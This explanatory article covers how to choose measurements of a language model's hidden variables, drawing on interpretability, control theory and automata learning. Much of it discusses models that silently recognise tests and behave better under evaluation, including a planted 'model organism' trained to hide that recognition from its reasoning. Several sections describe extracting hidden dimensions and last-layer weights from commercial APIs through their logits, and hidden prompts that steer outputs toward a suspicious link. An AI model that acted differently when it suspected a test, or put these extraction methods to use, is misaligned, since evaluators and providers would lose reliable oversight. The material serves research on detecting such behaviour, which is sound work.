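# Choosing which signals to measure when an AI system's internal variables are unknown

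## Internal states and the signals through which they can be read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developers adjust billions of numbers, called weights, until the program predicts text well and behaves roughly as they want. Because they don't write its rules themselves, they know little more than anyone else about the procedure it follows. Interpretability research tries to work out that procedure from the trained network. This is most needed when a model may behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, because its answers alone are then a poor guide. Investigators can turn to other signals, such as the model's written reasoning or the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. But they have no list of what the network keeps track of, so they must decide what to measure before knowing what there is to find.

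### How a language model produces text

The model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives the figures for a model whose weights anyone can download. The larger version, gpt-oss-120b, has a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens and accepts up to 131,072 of them at once. It turns each token into a vector, here a list of 2,880 numbers, and passes the vector through 36 layers. Every layer computes a correction and adds it to what came in. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) writes this standard update as

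$$x_{l+1} = x_l + F_l(x_l)$$

where $x_l$ is the vector entering layer $l$ and $F_l$ is the layer's own calculation. That calculation has two parts: attention, which brings in information from the vectors of earlier tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on the token's own vector. Since all layers add to one running total, researchers call that total the residual stream.

After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score for every entry in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws a token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Reasoning models produce a chain of thought in the same way before they begin the answer.

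One vector per token is a simplification for some current models. DeepSeek (2026) widened the residual stream of its V4 models into several parallel vectors. Each layer mixes these into one vector, transforms it, and writes the result back to the streams. According to *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?* (2026), a typical step in the 43-layer DeepSeek-V4-Flash draws on about two of its four streams, and the dominant stream changes from layer to layer. Most interpretability techniques assume a single stream, as *Ablate and Rescue* points out, so they do not apply directly to these models.

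### States, variables and channels

A system's internal state is everything inside it that, together with its next input, determines what it does next. During a conversation, a language model's weights stay constant and its activations change. An activation is the list of numbers the network computes at one layer for one token. The weights, the stored results from earlier tokens and the next token determine the probabilities for the token after that, so only the random draw from those probabilities is undetermined.

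The raw state is of little use. An investigator can read an activation at each combination of layer and token position, called a site. With 36 layers and a full context of 131,072 tokens, gpt-oss-120b has about 4.7 million sites, which hold some 13.6 billion numbers. Investigators therefore look for variables, which are quantities that describe the state in fewer terms, such as whether the model represents the user as a tester.

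A channel is any signal that an investigator can record from the system. The investigator's access determines which channels are available. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) adapts the usual terms for levels of access from software testing. With black-box access, an investigator can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access adds the ability to read and change activations and weights. Grey-box access covers a range between the two, and a common form adds token probabilities and little else to black-box access.

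Sources draw the boundaries between access levels differently. Casper and colleagues class fine-tuning, which is further training on examples the investigator chooses, as white-box access. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classes it as grey-box unless the evaluator also sets the training objective, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) puts it in a separate category with training data and internal documents. The table below follows Charnock and colleagues' access levels, and its last column uses the example of a model that suspects it is being tested.

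| Channel | What the investigator records | Access needed | How a suspected test might show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers and actions | Final text, tool calls, commands | Black-box | More cautious conduct on prompts that resemble tests |
| Token probabilities | The probability of each candidate next token, including tokens the software never draws | Grey-box | Raised probability for words such as "evaluation" |
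| Chain of thought | The reasoning written before the answer | Black-box, if the developer shows the raw reasoning | A remark that the prompt looks like a benchmark |
| Self-report | The reply to a direct question about the model itself | Black-box | "Yes" to the question whether the exchange was a test |
| Activations | The numbers at chosen sites | Grey-box for a limited view, white-box for all | A pattern that separates test prompts from ordinary ones |
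| Weights | The trained numbers themselves | White-box | A change in the weights after training on material about tests |
| Response to perturbation | The change in any other channel after the investigator alters an input, an activation or a weight | Black-box for inputs, white-box for activations and weights | Different conduct once the prompt denies that it is a test |

*Frontier AI Auditing* notes that outside evaluators often have access only to the signals in the black-box rows, and only at the developer's discretion. Developers have commercial reasons to limit access, since even token probabilities can reveal a model's internal dimensions if someone analyses enough of them, according to Charnock and colleagues. Models with downloadable weights don't have these access limits, and OpenAI also leaves the full chain of thought of its gpt-oss models visible.

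The main argument for deeper access is that testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possible inputs. Casper and colleagues therefore judge black-box methods unreliable for finding failures that only unusual inputs trigger. White-box access lets an investigator look for the mechanism behind a failure without first observing the failure. It does not remove the difficulty entirely, because activations, too, exist only for inputs that someone has run.

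### Present, used, and native to the system

A model may suspect that a prompt comes from a test and not mention it. "Suspect" here means that the model has an internal state reflecting recognition of a test, with no claim about experience. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026), in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, add the condition that this state does not cause the model to write any acknowledgement of the test. Unmentioned suspicion matters in practice because a model that behaves better when it recognises a test will pass safety tests from which evaluators can learn little about its ordinary behaviour. Evaluators have already found signs of such suspicion in released models.

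An investigator can first ask whether a channel contains the information at all. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined two channels in six open-weight models, and found the distinction between benchmark prompts and real users' messages in the activations but almost no sign of it in the text. For the activations, the study built a probe, a small classifier that predicts a named variable, from sixteen pairs of prompts that differed only in wording such as "a real user" and "an AI evaluator". At its best layer, the probe separated the two kinds of prompt in every model with an AUROC above 0.7. (The AUROC is the chance that a classifier ranks a random example of one kind above a random example of the other; 0.5 is guessing.) For the text, a second language model graded each output from 0 to 3 for signs of evaluation awareness, and at least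 93.9% of every model's outputs received a zero.

The two measures also did not agree prompt by prompt. Their rank correlation stayed below 0.19 in all models and layers, and in four of the six a randomly chosen direction did at least as well as the probe. However, I can't safely conclude from this that the text and the activations track different things.

Few grades were above zero, so a correlation would have been hard to detect, and every prompt in the comparison came from a single honesty benchmark. The finding of presence shows only that benchmark items and users' messages leave different traces. The items and messages differ in topic, style and length as well as purpose, although the sixteen pairs used to build the probe hold the first three nearly constant.

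A system can contain information without using it. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained very small networks on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on the most recent one still open. Probes could read the depth of nesting from the residual stream. When the researchers deleted the directions that carried depth, accuracy on the harder versions of the task did not fall. When they blocked attention to the matching opening bracket, accuracy on distant pairs fell by about 97 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points when they blocked a random attention link. Further experiments indicated that the same depth directions help to steer attention at an earlier step, so the deletion result shows only that the network did not use them at the point where they were deleted.

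*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes the reverse mismatch in image models that count objects. At some middle-layer sites, a probe recovers little about the count, but swapping in activations from another image flips the answer. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compared two rankings of the same internal features, one by how heavily a probe relied on them and one by how strongly they moved the model's true-or-false answer. It concluded that many of the features a probe reads do not drive behaviour.

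A model uses its silent suspicion of being tested if it would act differently without it. Heidari and colleagues tried to increase the suspicion rather than remove it, by pushing activations towards the "evaluation" end of the probe's direction while the model wrote. In three of the four models they tried, the average awareness grade rose by between roughly 0.2 and 1.5 points. The fourth gave irregular results and often returned nothing. The direction can therefore make a model talk about tests, but this experiment doesn't show whether an undisturbed model relies on it when deciding how to behave.

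A variable that suits the investigator may not be one the system itself uses. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) describes a small transformer that learned modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a clock. The network had learned a method based on Fourier transforms, which represent numbers as combinations of waves, and researchers understood this only in retrospect. If they had searched for the carried digits that a person might use, they would have been looking for the wrong variable.

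"Test awareness" may be a label of that sort. Donnelly and colleagues sorted the remarks that an ordinary model, Qwen3.5-27B, made in its reasoning. On multiple-choice exam questions, remarks that the prompt looked like a test question appeared in 34.5% of cases, and remarks that the request had an evaluative purpose never appeared. On a set of harmful requests, the figures were 0.5% and 14.0%, respectively. The phrase covers both kinds of remark, but the network may well have separate variables for exam-like format and suspicious motive, and a probe for "test awareness" could pick up either or a blend.

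### Why the choice is hard

Most methods require the investigator to name a variable first. Sharkey and colleagues call this the concept-based approach. The investigator proposes a concept, collects labelled examples, and looks for the part of the network that corresponds to it. This approach cannot find a concept that nobody proposed, and its findings are correlations. The alternative is to divide the network into parts first and name them afterwards, but then the investigator has to choose how to divide it. The obvious parts make poor units because single neurons and attention heads respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread across layers.

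The number of places to look is another difficulty. A search over all 4.7 million sites of gpt-oss-120b, using a test with a 1% false positive rate, would flag about 47,000 sites even if none of them carried the variable. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with four streams, 43 layers and a context of a million tokens, has about 172 million vectors to search. Researchers therefore examine only a few layers and often one token, usually the last of the prompt, and this choice can change the result. In Nemotron3-49B, one of the six models that Heidari and colleagues studied, the last token separated test prompts from ordinary ones in the earliest layers but then did no better than chance. When they averaged over all the tokens, the separation reappeared in the middle layers, where reading only the last token would have missed it.

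### Planted behaviours

Even a well-chosen measurement has to be checked against something, and if a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't say so, there is no outside record of the suspicion. Asking the model afterwards changes the input, so its reply does not establish what it recognised the first time. Knowing where the prompt came from does not settle the question either, because a model may mistake a benchmark item for an ordinary request, and a real user may be trying to test the model.

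A planted behaviour is a hidden tendency that researchers deliberately train into a model. They therefore know what a correct investigation should find and can score each method against it. Some planted behaviours are constant, such as a secret word that the model must never reveal. But a model's suspicion that it is being tested varies from prompt to prompt, so Donnelly and colleagues needed a label for every exchange.

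Investigators generated 164,470 fictional documents about a family of models that add the sign § to an answer whenever they believe they are under evaluation, and trained Qwen3.5-27B on them. The model learned to add the sign but also discussed it at length in its reasoning. The investigators then trained it on reasoning that another model had edited to remove this discussion, after which it largely stopped discussing the sign but kept using it. They could then hide the sign's meaning from their detection methods, apply those methods to activations from before the sign appeared, and count how often each was right. None of the three families of methods they tried was reliable, and they could not have established this without the sign.

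The label is only as good as the match between the sign and the model's suspicion that it is being evaluated. The unmodified model almost never produced the sign. Telling the trained model that the exchange was not an evaluation brought the rate below 1% on every set of prompts in that comparison, and telling it that the exchange was an evaluation raised the rate on a set of harmful requests from 5.0% to 94.3%. But on two sets of tool-use tasks, the model produced the sign only 6.3% and 0.4% of the time, even when told it was being evaluated. A missing sign on those tasks may mean that the model suspected nothing, or only that its training, which did not include tasks of that kind, did not generalize to them.

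## When outputs determine the internal state: results from systems theory

When investigators plant a behaviour in an AI system, they can check a measurement against a known answer. For simpler systems whose equations are known, engineers can prove in advance whether the outputs determine the internal state. Rudolf Kalman introduced this property, called observability, in 1960. The theory built on it also shows what engineers cannot learn from any amount of output data.

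### Kalman's rank test

Suppose that a system's state is a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, which changes by the same linear rule at every step. The investigator cannot read $x$ itself, only an output $y$ that combines some of its numbers:

$$x_{t+1} = A x_t, \qquad y_t = C x_t$$

The matrix $A$ is the rule for change, and $C$ describes the sensor. (For a system that changes continuously, the first equation becomes $x' = Ax$ and the test stays the same.) The first reading is $Cx_0$. By the second reading the rule has acted once, so the sensor shows $CAx_0$, and the third reading is $CA^2x_0$. Every reading is therefore a known combination of the same $n$ unknowns, the numbers in the starting state. Stacking these combinations gives the observability matrix:

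$$\mathcal{O} = \begin{bmatrix} C \\ CA \\ \vdots \\ CA^{n-1} \end{bmatrix}$$

The readings determine the starting state if and only if this matrix has rank $n$. *Differential Games for Compositional Handling of Competing Control Tasks* (2026) uses this form of the test. The rank is the size of the largest set of rows in which no row is a linear combination of the others. The matrix can stop at $CA^{n-1}$ because all later rows are linear combinations of the earlier ones.

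Take an object that moves along a line at constant velocity. Its state is its position $p$ and its velocity $v$. At each step the position gains the velocity, and the velocity stays as it was:

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

A position sensor has $C = (1 \;\; 0)$, so $CA = (1 \;\; 1)$. The two rows are independent, so the rank is 2. If the sensor reads 3 and then 5, the object started at 3 with velocity 2, although the sensor didn't measure velocity directly.

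A velocity sensor has $C = (0 \;\; 1)$, and $CA$ is $(0 \;\; 1)$ again, so the rank is 1. The sensor reads 2, 2, 2 whether the object started at 3 or at 300, and more readings never reveal the starting position. The investigator can still predict every future reading perfectly, so predicting a system's outputs doesn't prove that the investigator knows its state.

*Controllability and Observability in Multivariable Control Systems* (Gilbert, 1963) traced inaccurate stability analyses to describing systems only by their inputs and outputs, which can leave out part of the internal dynamics. *Mathematical Description of Linear Dynamical Systems* (Kalman, 1963) showed that the relation between a linear system's inputs and outputs determines only the part of the system that is both observable and controllable (able to be steered by the inputs).

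### The same outputs in different coordinates

The rank test assumes that the investigator already knows $A$ and $C$. Without them, even perfect data leave a choice open. Take any invertible matrix $T$ and describe the state by $z = Tx$ instead. The rule becomes $TAT^{-1}$ and the sensor becomes $CT^{-1}$. After $k$ steps the new system's output is

$$CT^{-1}\,(TAT^{-1})^k\,Tx_0 = CA^kx_0$$

which is exactly the old output.

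For the moving object, one such $T$ replaces position and velocity with the current position and the next position. The rule is then

$$TAT^{-1} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ -1 & 2 \end{bmatrix}$$

and the sensor still reads the first number. Started at 3 and 5, this system also produces 3, 5, 7, but neither of its two numbers is a velocity. Someone who asks whether the system "really" keeps track of velocity cannot learn the answer from its outputs. The outputs do fix the smallest number of state variables that can produce them, here two. The system may have more, because any number of variables that never affect the output could sit beside these two.

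The same difficulty applies to a variable such as "the user is thought to be a tester". Outputs can show that the model distinguishes two situations without showing whether it uses that one variable or two others that together have the same effect.

### Unknown parameters

Observability concerns an unknown state in a system with a known structure, while structural identifiability concerns unknown parameters, such as the entries of $A$ and $C$. *Framing local structural identifiability and observability in terms of parameter-state symmetries* (2026) defines a parameter as identifiable, and a state as observable, if changing it always changes the outputs. "Structural" means that the analysis assumes perfect, noise-free data.

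Suppose the position sensor multiplies the position by an unknown factor $c$. It reads 3, 5, 7 if $c = 1$, the starting position $p$ is 3 and the velocity $v$ is 2. It gives the same readings if $c = 2$, $p = 1.5$ and $v = 1$. The readings determine the products $cp$ and $cv$, but not $c$, $p$ or $v$ separately. If the investigator had placed the object at 3, the first reading would give $c$. Known starting conditions often restore identifiability in this way, according to *A Tutorial on Symbolic Structural Identifiability Analysis of ODE Models in Julia* (2026).

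The choice of experiment also matters. If the object starts at rest, its position stays at 3, and even a complete record of position and velocity shows nothing about how velocity changes position. *Limits of Learning Linear Dynamics from Experiments* (2026) calls the part of the state space that an experiment can reach the "visible subspace". It proves that the data do not constrain the system's behaviour outside this subspace, and concludes that any claim about mechanism holds only relative to it. Similarly, if a set of prompts never puts a language model into the states of interest, reading more activations on the same prompts would not show how the model behaves in those states.

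### Reconstructing a state from one quantity

Kalman's test is for linear rules. In 1981 the mathematician Floris Takens proved a counterpart for nonlinear ones, the delay-embedding theorem. It assumes that the state moves on a smooth, bounded and closed surface of dimension $d$, and that a fixed rule, smooth and reversible, takes each state to the next. The investigator records a single smooth quantity $y$ without error and collects consecutive readings into a list:

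$$(y_t,\; y_{t+1},\; \dots,\; y_{t+2d})$$

For generic choices of the rule and the quantity, different states always give different lists, and the correspondence is smooth in both directions. The lists therefore form a copy of the original state space in new coordinates. If the state space has dimension $d$, $2d+1$ readings give the copy enough room to avoid crossing itself. For example, a closed loop has dimension 1, so $2d+1$ is 3. The loop may cross itself when drawn on paper, but in three dimensions a slight nudge separates the strands.

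"Generic" excludes exceptional cases that an arbitrarily small change would remove. The velocity sensor is such a case, although the theorem does not strictly cover the moving object because its position has no limit. If the sensor picks up a trace of position and reads $v + 0.001p$, the rank rises from 1 to 2 and two readings determine the whole state. Those readings would be useless in practice, because an error of 0.01 in each could make the computed velocity wrong by 20 and the position wrong by about 20,000. Takens' theorem has the same weakness, since it guarantees that a reconstruction exists but not that noisy data can deliver it. The reconstructed coordinates are also unlabeled.

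The linear case shows why past readings can stand in for a state. *Predictability of Observables of Dynamical Systems* (2026) uses a measured quantity's successive derivatives instead of delayed readings. After finitely many derivatives, each new one is a fixed combination of the earlier ones. Similarly, the position sensor's next reading is always twice the latest one minus the one before.

### Recovering only the variables that matter

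An investigator rarely needs the whole state. In the linear case, the readings determine a combination of state variables whenever its coefficient vector is a linear combination of the rows of $\mathcal{O}$, even if the rank of $\mathcal{O}$ is below $n$. For example, the velocity sensor fails Kalman's test but is adequate for someone who only wants the velocity.

Kang, Xu and Zhou (2022), in *The Observability in Unobservable Systems*, measured how observable a single chosen variable is. Their index divides the largest possible error in that variable by the size of the error in the readings, so a lower value means the variable can be estimated more accurately. They tested it on Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, using 49 values along a line and sensors at points 20, 21, 29 and 30. The system as a whole was practically unobservable, but the index for the value at point 25, between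 the sensors, was 4.4 after ten time steps and 0.8 after twenty. For point 12, it was about 11,900.

They also trained a neural network to estimate the value at point 25 from the readings. Moving the sensors slightly outwards, to points 18, 19, 30 and 31, raised the average index from about 4 to 43. The move hardly affected the network's error without noise, but raised it from 0.023 to 0.080 with noise. A comparison on clean data would therefore have missed most of the difference between the two sets of sensors. Kang and colleagues needed the flow's equations to compute the index and to generate examples with known answers, and nobody has such equations for a variable like suspicion of being tested.

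### Text as the output of a language model

Kalman's original question is easy to answer for a model with downloadable weights, because anyone who knows the weights and the full text can run the model and compute every activation. In some models, the activations also determine the text. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) builds on a proof by Nikolaou and colleagues that, under conditions GPT-2 meets, no two texts produce the same set of last-layer vectors. Those vectors therefore contain every fact about the input text in some form, so finding one there with a sufficiently flexible method is unsurprising. Even with full access, we don't know which coordinates describe the state usefully, and the same activations can have rival explanations.

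A user of a closed model may not know the full input text, because providers often place a hidden system prompt before the user's message. *Meanings and Feelings of Large Language Models* (Liu, Soatto and colleagues, 2024) tested how much the visible text reveals in this case. The researchers put one of 100 hidden tokens in front of ordinary sentences and had the model always choose the most likely next token. Up to about 35% of the hidden tokens led to identical text in GPT-2, even over 100 tokens of output, and about 20% did in LLaMA-2-7B. Many of these hidden tokens may have made no difference worth knowing about. But the researchers also constructed hidden prompts, made of numbers instead of words, that left the output unchanged up to a chosen point and then made the model recommend a suspicious link.

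When Liu and colleagues optimised the user's input to separate the hidden tokens, the largest group that could not be distinguished using GPT-2's text shrank to about 1%.

### The rank of the logits

Token probabilities carry much more than the chosen words. The last step of a typical language model has the same form as Kalman's sensor equation:

$$z = Wh$$

Here $h$ is the last hidden vector, $W$ is a fixed matrix with one row for each vocabulary entry, and $z$ is the list of token scores, called logits. Converting the logits into probabilities loses only a constant added to all of them. In gpt-oss-120b, $z$ has 201,088 entries but $h$ has only 2,880, so every possible list of logits lies in a space of at most 2,880 dimensions. If an investigator stacks the logits from more than 2,880 varied prompts in a matrix, its rank will stop growing at 2,880, the model's hidden width.

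Two groups used this in 2024 to measure commercial models from outside. Rounding errors make the rank of real data inexact, so they computed singular values, which measure how strongly the data extend in each independent direction, and looked for a sharp drop. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used an interface that showed only the top five log-probabilities but let users raise the scores of chosen tokens. By raising a few tokens at a time into the top five, they could reconstruct the full list. They found widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models, which OpenAI confirmed, and recovered the last layer of both for under $20.

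In *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*, Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) saw the drop for gpt-3.5-turbo between 4,600 and 4,650. They guessed that the true width was 4,096, because widths are usually powers of two and corrupted outputs can only raise the rank. OpenAI and Google have since restricted their interfaces.

The rank counts the directions that the model detectably uses, which may be fewer than its hidden dimensions. Carlini and colleagues measured a rank of 757 for GPT-2 Small, which has 768 hidden dimensions. At higher numerical precision, all 768 directions appeared, but about a dozen were very weak. The rank can also differ from the number of underlying variables. In *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing*, Khilar (2026) built a toy network of width 64 whose hidden vectors depended on only eight underlying quantities. Its logits had rank 40, because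 a curved eight-dimensional surface can extend in many more than eight directions.

The coordinate ambiguity returns here. For any invertible matrix $G$,

$$Wh = (WG)(G^{-1}h)$$

so the logits fix the hidden vector only up to a linear map. In most models a normalisation step gives $h$ a fixed length just before $W$ acts, which in principle narrows the ambiguity to a rotation. Carlini and colleagues proved that no analysis of the logits can remove it entirely. It is therefore meaningless to ask, from outputs alone, what the seventeenth number of the hidden vector stands for. A linear probe, on the other hand, does not depend on the choice of coordinates. If the full logits are available and accurate, such a probe can in principle find in them anything that it could find in the last hidden vector.

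That vector need only contain what the model needs to predict the next token. If the model suspects it is being tested, and this will affect the end of its answer, the suspicion may be stored in the middle layers or in the saved results from earlier tokens without changing the current probabilities. Later readings of the probabilities may still reveal it, as the second position reading revealed the velocity.

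Golowich, Liu and Shetty (2025), in *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models*, extended the matrix accordingly. Each row stands for a text so far, each group of columns for a possible continuation, and the entries are the logits that follow when the two are joined. They proved that this matrix has rank at most $d$ at every length exactly when a simpler system can reproduce the model. That system has a state of $d$ numbers and the update

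$$x_t = A_{z_t,t}\,x_{t-1}$$

where $z_t$ is the token just drawn, so the system differs from Kalman's in having a separate matrix for each token and time step. They also showed that queries can teach an investigator such a system efficiently.

Real models fit this description only approximately. The singular values of the extended matrix decline gradually, with the $i$-th roughly proportional to $i^{-\alpha}$, so no sharp drop marks the number of dimensions. If $\alpha$ is above one half, then for any given accuracy a fixed rank is enough, however large the matrix grows. Golowich and colleagues measured 0.536 for the trained model OLMo-7b, and 0.374 for a smaller OLMo model before training. The trained value is so close to the threshold that the fixed rank could be enormous. If the same law held without limit, capturing 90% of the matrix's sum of squared entries would take tens of trillions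 of dimensions.

The approximation was still good enough to generate text. The researchers expressed one prompt as a weighted combination of other prompts, then continued it using only the logits that followed those other prompts. The result matched the real model more closely than any of their baselines did, even when the other prompts were scrambled nonsense.

### Assumptions that fail for large networks

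Kalman's test requires a fixed linear rule, but a language model's calculation is nonlinear and takes in a new token at every step. Hermann and Krener (1977) extended the theory to nonlinear systems, but their rank test requires smoothness. Liu and colleagues point out that language models do not meet this condition when the state is a window of discrete tokens. Mamba, a design that carries an explicit state vector from token to token, is the closest match to the classical setting. *Controllability Analysis of State Space-based Language Model* (2025) adapts an observability calculation to Mamba, scoring each token by its influence on later outputs, and describes such work on large models as at an early stage.

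A language model also fails to meet the conditions of Takens' theorem. Its state has no fixed dimension, because the stored results from earlier tokens grow with the conversation. Even if the state were a single vector of 2,880 numbers, the theorem could require 5,761 consecutive readings from a system running undisturbed. Each randomly drawn token disturbs the model by becoming its next input, although the investigator can see which token the software drew.

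Noise affects some results more than others. In Khilar's tests on a network of width 64, the measured rank was still 64 when the noise was as large as the logits, but the error in the recovered last layer grew in proportion to the noise.

Below the last layer, the obstacle is internal differences that don't affect the outputs, rather than noise. In the toy network with eight underlying quantities, Khilar could change 1,792 of the 2,048 weights in one matrix without altering any output, because no input reached the directions on which those weights act. Adding two neurons that cancelled each other also left the outputs unchanged. Such differences affect behaviour only if some new input reaches the unused directions. In a large network, an investigator cannot try every input to check for this, and a variable may affect the output only after a continuation that nobody has thought to test.

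## Finding unknown variables by experiment

Kalman's test requires knowing a system's equations, or at least their general form. An investigator who knows neither can still choose inputs, record what happens, and revise the list of variables until the record makes sense. Cyberneticians and automata theorists worked out the logic of such experiments in the 1950s, and researchers have since applied it to small neural networks.

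### Ashby's criterion

In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby (1956) described an experimenter with a pendulum 40 cm long. The experimenter pulls it 30° to one side, lets go, and records its angle every quarter of a second: 30°, 10°, −24°. It appears that 10° leads to −24°. To check, the experimenter holds the pendulum at 10° and releases it, but a quarter of a second later it is at 3°, so the same angle has been followed by two different angles.

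The angle alone is therefore not a state. Adding the mass of the bob does not help, because the mass was the same in both runs. Adding the angular velocity does help, because the pendulum was moving when it passed 10° in the first run and was at rest there in the second. By this criterion, a set of variables is adequate when its present values, together with the input, determine its next values. If they don't, the set is missing at least one variable. Ashby counted the discovery of vitamins as an example, because rats on a given diet did not behave consistently until Gowland Hopkins took vitamins into account.

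The criterion shows that a variable is missing but doesn't identify which one. The choice of coordinates also remains as open as it was for the moving object.

Ashby then turned to a sealed box with two possible inputs, α and β, and four possible outputs, f, g, h and j. The experimenter keeps a running record of inputs and outputs, then sorts its sixteen transitions by the input and the current output. Each cell below gives the output that came next:

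| Input | from f | from g | from h | from j |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | f | j | j | f |
| β | h | not observed | h | f |

Whenever a transition occurred more than once, the result was the same, so the visible output is an adequate state for this box. The experimenter can never fill the gap in the table, which is what β would have done at g, because the box showed g only at the start and no input brings it back.

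When the same observed state has different successors, the experimenter can look for more variables or settle for predicting probabilities, as with a roulette wheel. Earlier events can also substitute for a variable that can't be observed. In another of Ashby's examples, a switch magnetises a tape inside a calculator, and ten minutes later the calculator prints 1 or 2 depending on the tape. An observer who can see the tape predicts the result from the present state, while one who can't must refer to the switch and will say that the machine has a memory. Investigators with only black-box access to a language model are like the observer who can't see the tape. If an early remark changes the answer to a later question, they can include the remark in their description, while white-box access would let them look for the trace it left in the activations.

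### Moore's experiments on sequential machines

In the same year the mathematician Edward Moore published "Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines". Moore's machines have a finite number of states. Each state has an output, and the current state and the input symbol together determine the next state. An experiment consists of feeding in a sequence of symbols and recording the outputs. Two states are distinguishable if some sequence produces different outputs from them. Otherwise they count as one state, even if they differ physically. If all $n$ states of a machine are distinguishable, any given pair can be distinguished by a sequence of at most $n-1$ symbols.

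Even if every pair of possible starting states can be told apart by some experiment, it may be impossible to identify the starting state. For example, a box has two buttons and a lamp that is initially dark. If the box is "left-live", the left button turns the lamp on permanently and the right button permanently disables the box. If it is "right-live", the buttons have the opposite effects. If it is already disabled, neither button does anything. Suppose an investigator presses the left button and the lamp stays dark. The box was either right-live or disabled, but it is now disabled in either case, so pressing more buttons can't show which. With two identical boxes, the investigator could press a different button on each. Anyone with a language model's weights can run similar tests by restarting the model from the same text as often as they like.

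Moore also proved that no finite set of experiments can identify a machine about which nothing is known, because some other machine would give the same results and differ only on an input that nobody has tried. An investigator who knows an upper limit on the number of states and can restart the machine can identify its behaviour by trying every input sequence up to a certain length, but the number of sequences grows exponentially with that length.

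### Angluin's L* algorithm

In 1987 the computer scientist Dana Angluin published L*, a much more efficient procedure for learning a machine that accepts some strings and rejects the rest. The learner may ask two kinds of question. In a membership query, it asks whether the machine accepts a particular string. In an equivalence query, it proposes a complete machine and asks whether that machine is correct. If not, the learner receives a counterexample, which is a string that one machine accepts and the other rejects.

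The learner keeps a table whose rows are prefixes, which are strings that bring the machine to some state, and whose columns are suffixes, which test that state. An entry is 1 if the machine accepts the prefix followed by the suffix, and 0 otherwise. Prefixes with identical rows count as the same state until a test separates them. The steps below follow the University of Oxford lecture notes *Exactly Learning Regular Languages Using Membership and Equivalence Queries*.

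1. Begin with the empty string as the only prefix and the only suffix. Use membership queries to fill in the rows for the chosen prefixes and for each of them extended by one letter.
2. If an extended prefix has a row that no chosen prefix has, it leads to a new state. Add it to the chosen prefixes and fill in the table again.
3. When every extension matches a chosen prefix, build a machine with one state per chosen prefix and propose it in an equivalence query.
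4. If a counterexample comes back, use it to find a suffix that separates two strings the table had treated as one state. Add that suffix as a column and return to filling in the table.

Suppose a machine reads strings of a's and b's and accepts those in which the number of a's is divisible by 3. The empty string has no a's, so the machine accepts it. The machine rejects "a", so the learner adds a second state. The machine also rejects "aa", and with only the empty suffix as a test, the learner can't distinguish "aa" from "a". It therefore proposes a two-state machine that accepts exactly the strings with no a's.

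The learner receives the counterexample "aaa", which the real machine accepts but the proposed machine rejects. To locate the error, the learner replaces successively longer beginnings of the counterexample with the prefix that the proposed machine considers equivalent, and tests each result on the real machine. Replacing the first letter with its equivalent prefix, "a", leaves "aaa", which the real machine accepts. Replacing the first two letters with "a" gives "aa", which it rejects. The answer has changed, so "a" and "aa" must lead to different states, and the remaining suffix "a" distinguishes them.

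| Prefix | Empty suffix | Suffix "a" | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1 | 0 | remainder 0 |
| a | 0 | 0 | remainder 1 |
| aa | 0 | 1 | remainder 2 |
| b | 1 | 0 | remainder 0 |
| ab | 0 | 0 | remainder 1 |
| aaa | 1 | 0 | remainder 0 |
| aab | 0 | 1 | remainder 2 |

The last four rows are extensions. Each matches one of the three chosen prefixes, so the learner proposes a machine with three states, which is correct. The learner needed two proposals and the answers for eleven different strings to find it.

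The second column is in effect a new channel, which records the machine's response to one more "a". The counterexample showed that this response was worth measuring, so the learner did not have to guess. A person added the names in the last column. The learner found the three states and the moves between them without using the concept of a remainder.

For a machine with $m$ states and an alphabet of $k$ letters, L* proposes at most $m$ machines and needs at most $m^2(1+k)$ membership queries to fill in the table, plus about $m\log n$ to analyse counterexamples of length up to $n$. It never proposes more states than the real machine needs, because it assigns two prefixes to different states only when a test has distinguished them.

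### Extracting automata from neural networks

An investigator can answer a membership query by running the trained network on the string. Nobody can answer an equivalence query exactly, because that would require comparing the network with the proposed machine on infinitely many strings. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) approximates the answer using the network's internal state. The networks it studies are recurrent, so they read one symbol at a time and update a single state vector after each.

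The method divides the space of state vectors into regions, starting with one, and treats each region as a state of a second, rough machine. It explores this machine and the one L* proposes side by side. When the two classify a string differently, it runs the network on that string. If L*'s machine was wrong, the string is a counterexample. If the regions were too coarse, the method splits one of them. Every counterexample is therefore genuine, but agreement between the two machines does not guarantee that either matches the network.

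An older approach fixed the regions in advance by cutting each dimension of the state vector into equal intervals. On the networks that Weiss and colleagues trained on random ten-state machines, using two intervals per dimension often produced over 60,000 states without completing a machine in 1,000 seconds. Their own method usually found about ten states within 30 seconds, because it made a new distinction only when some input required one.

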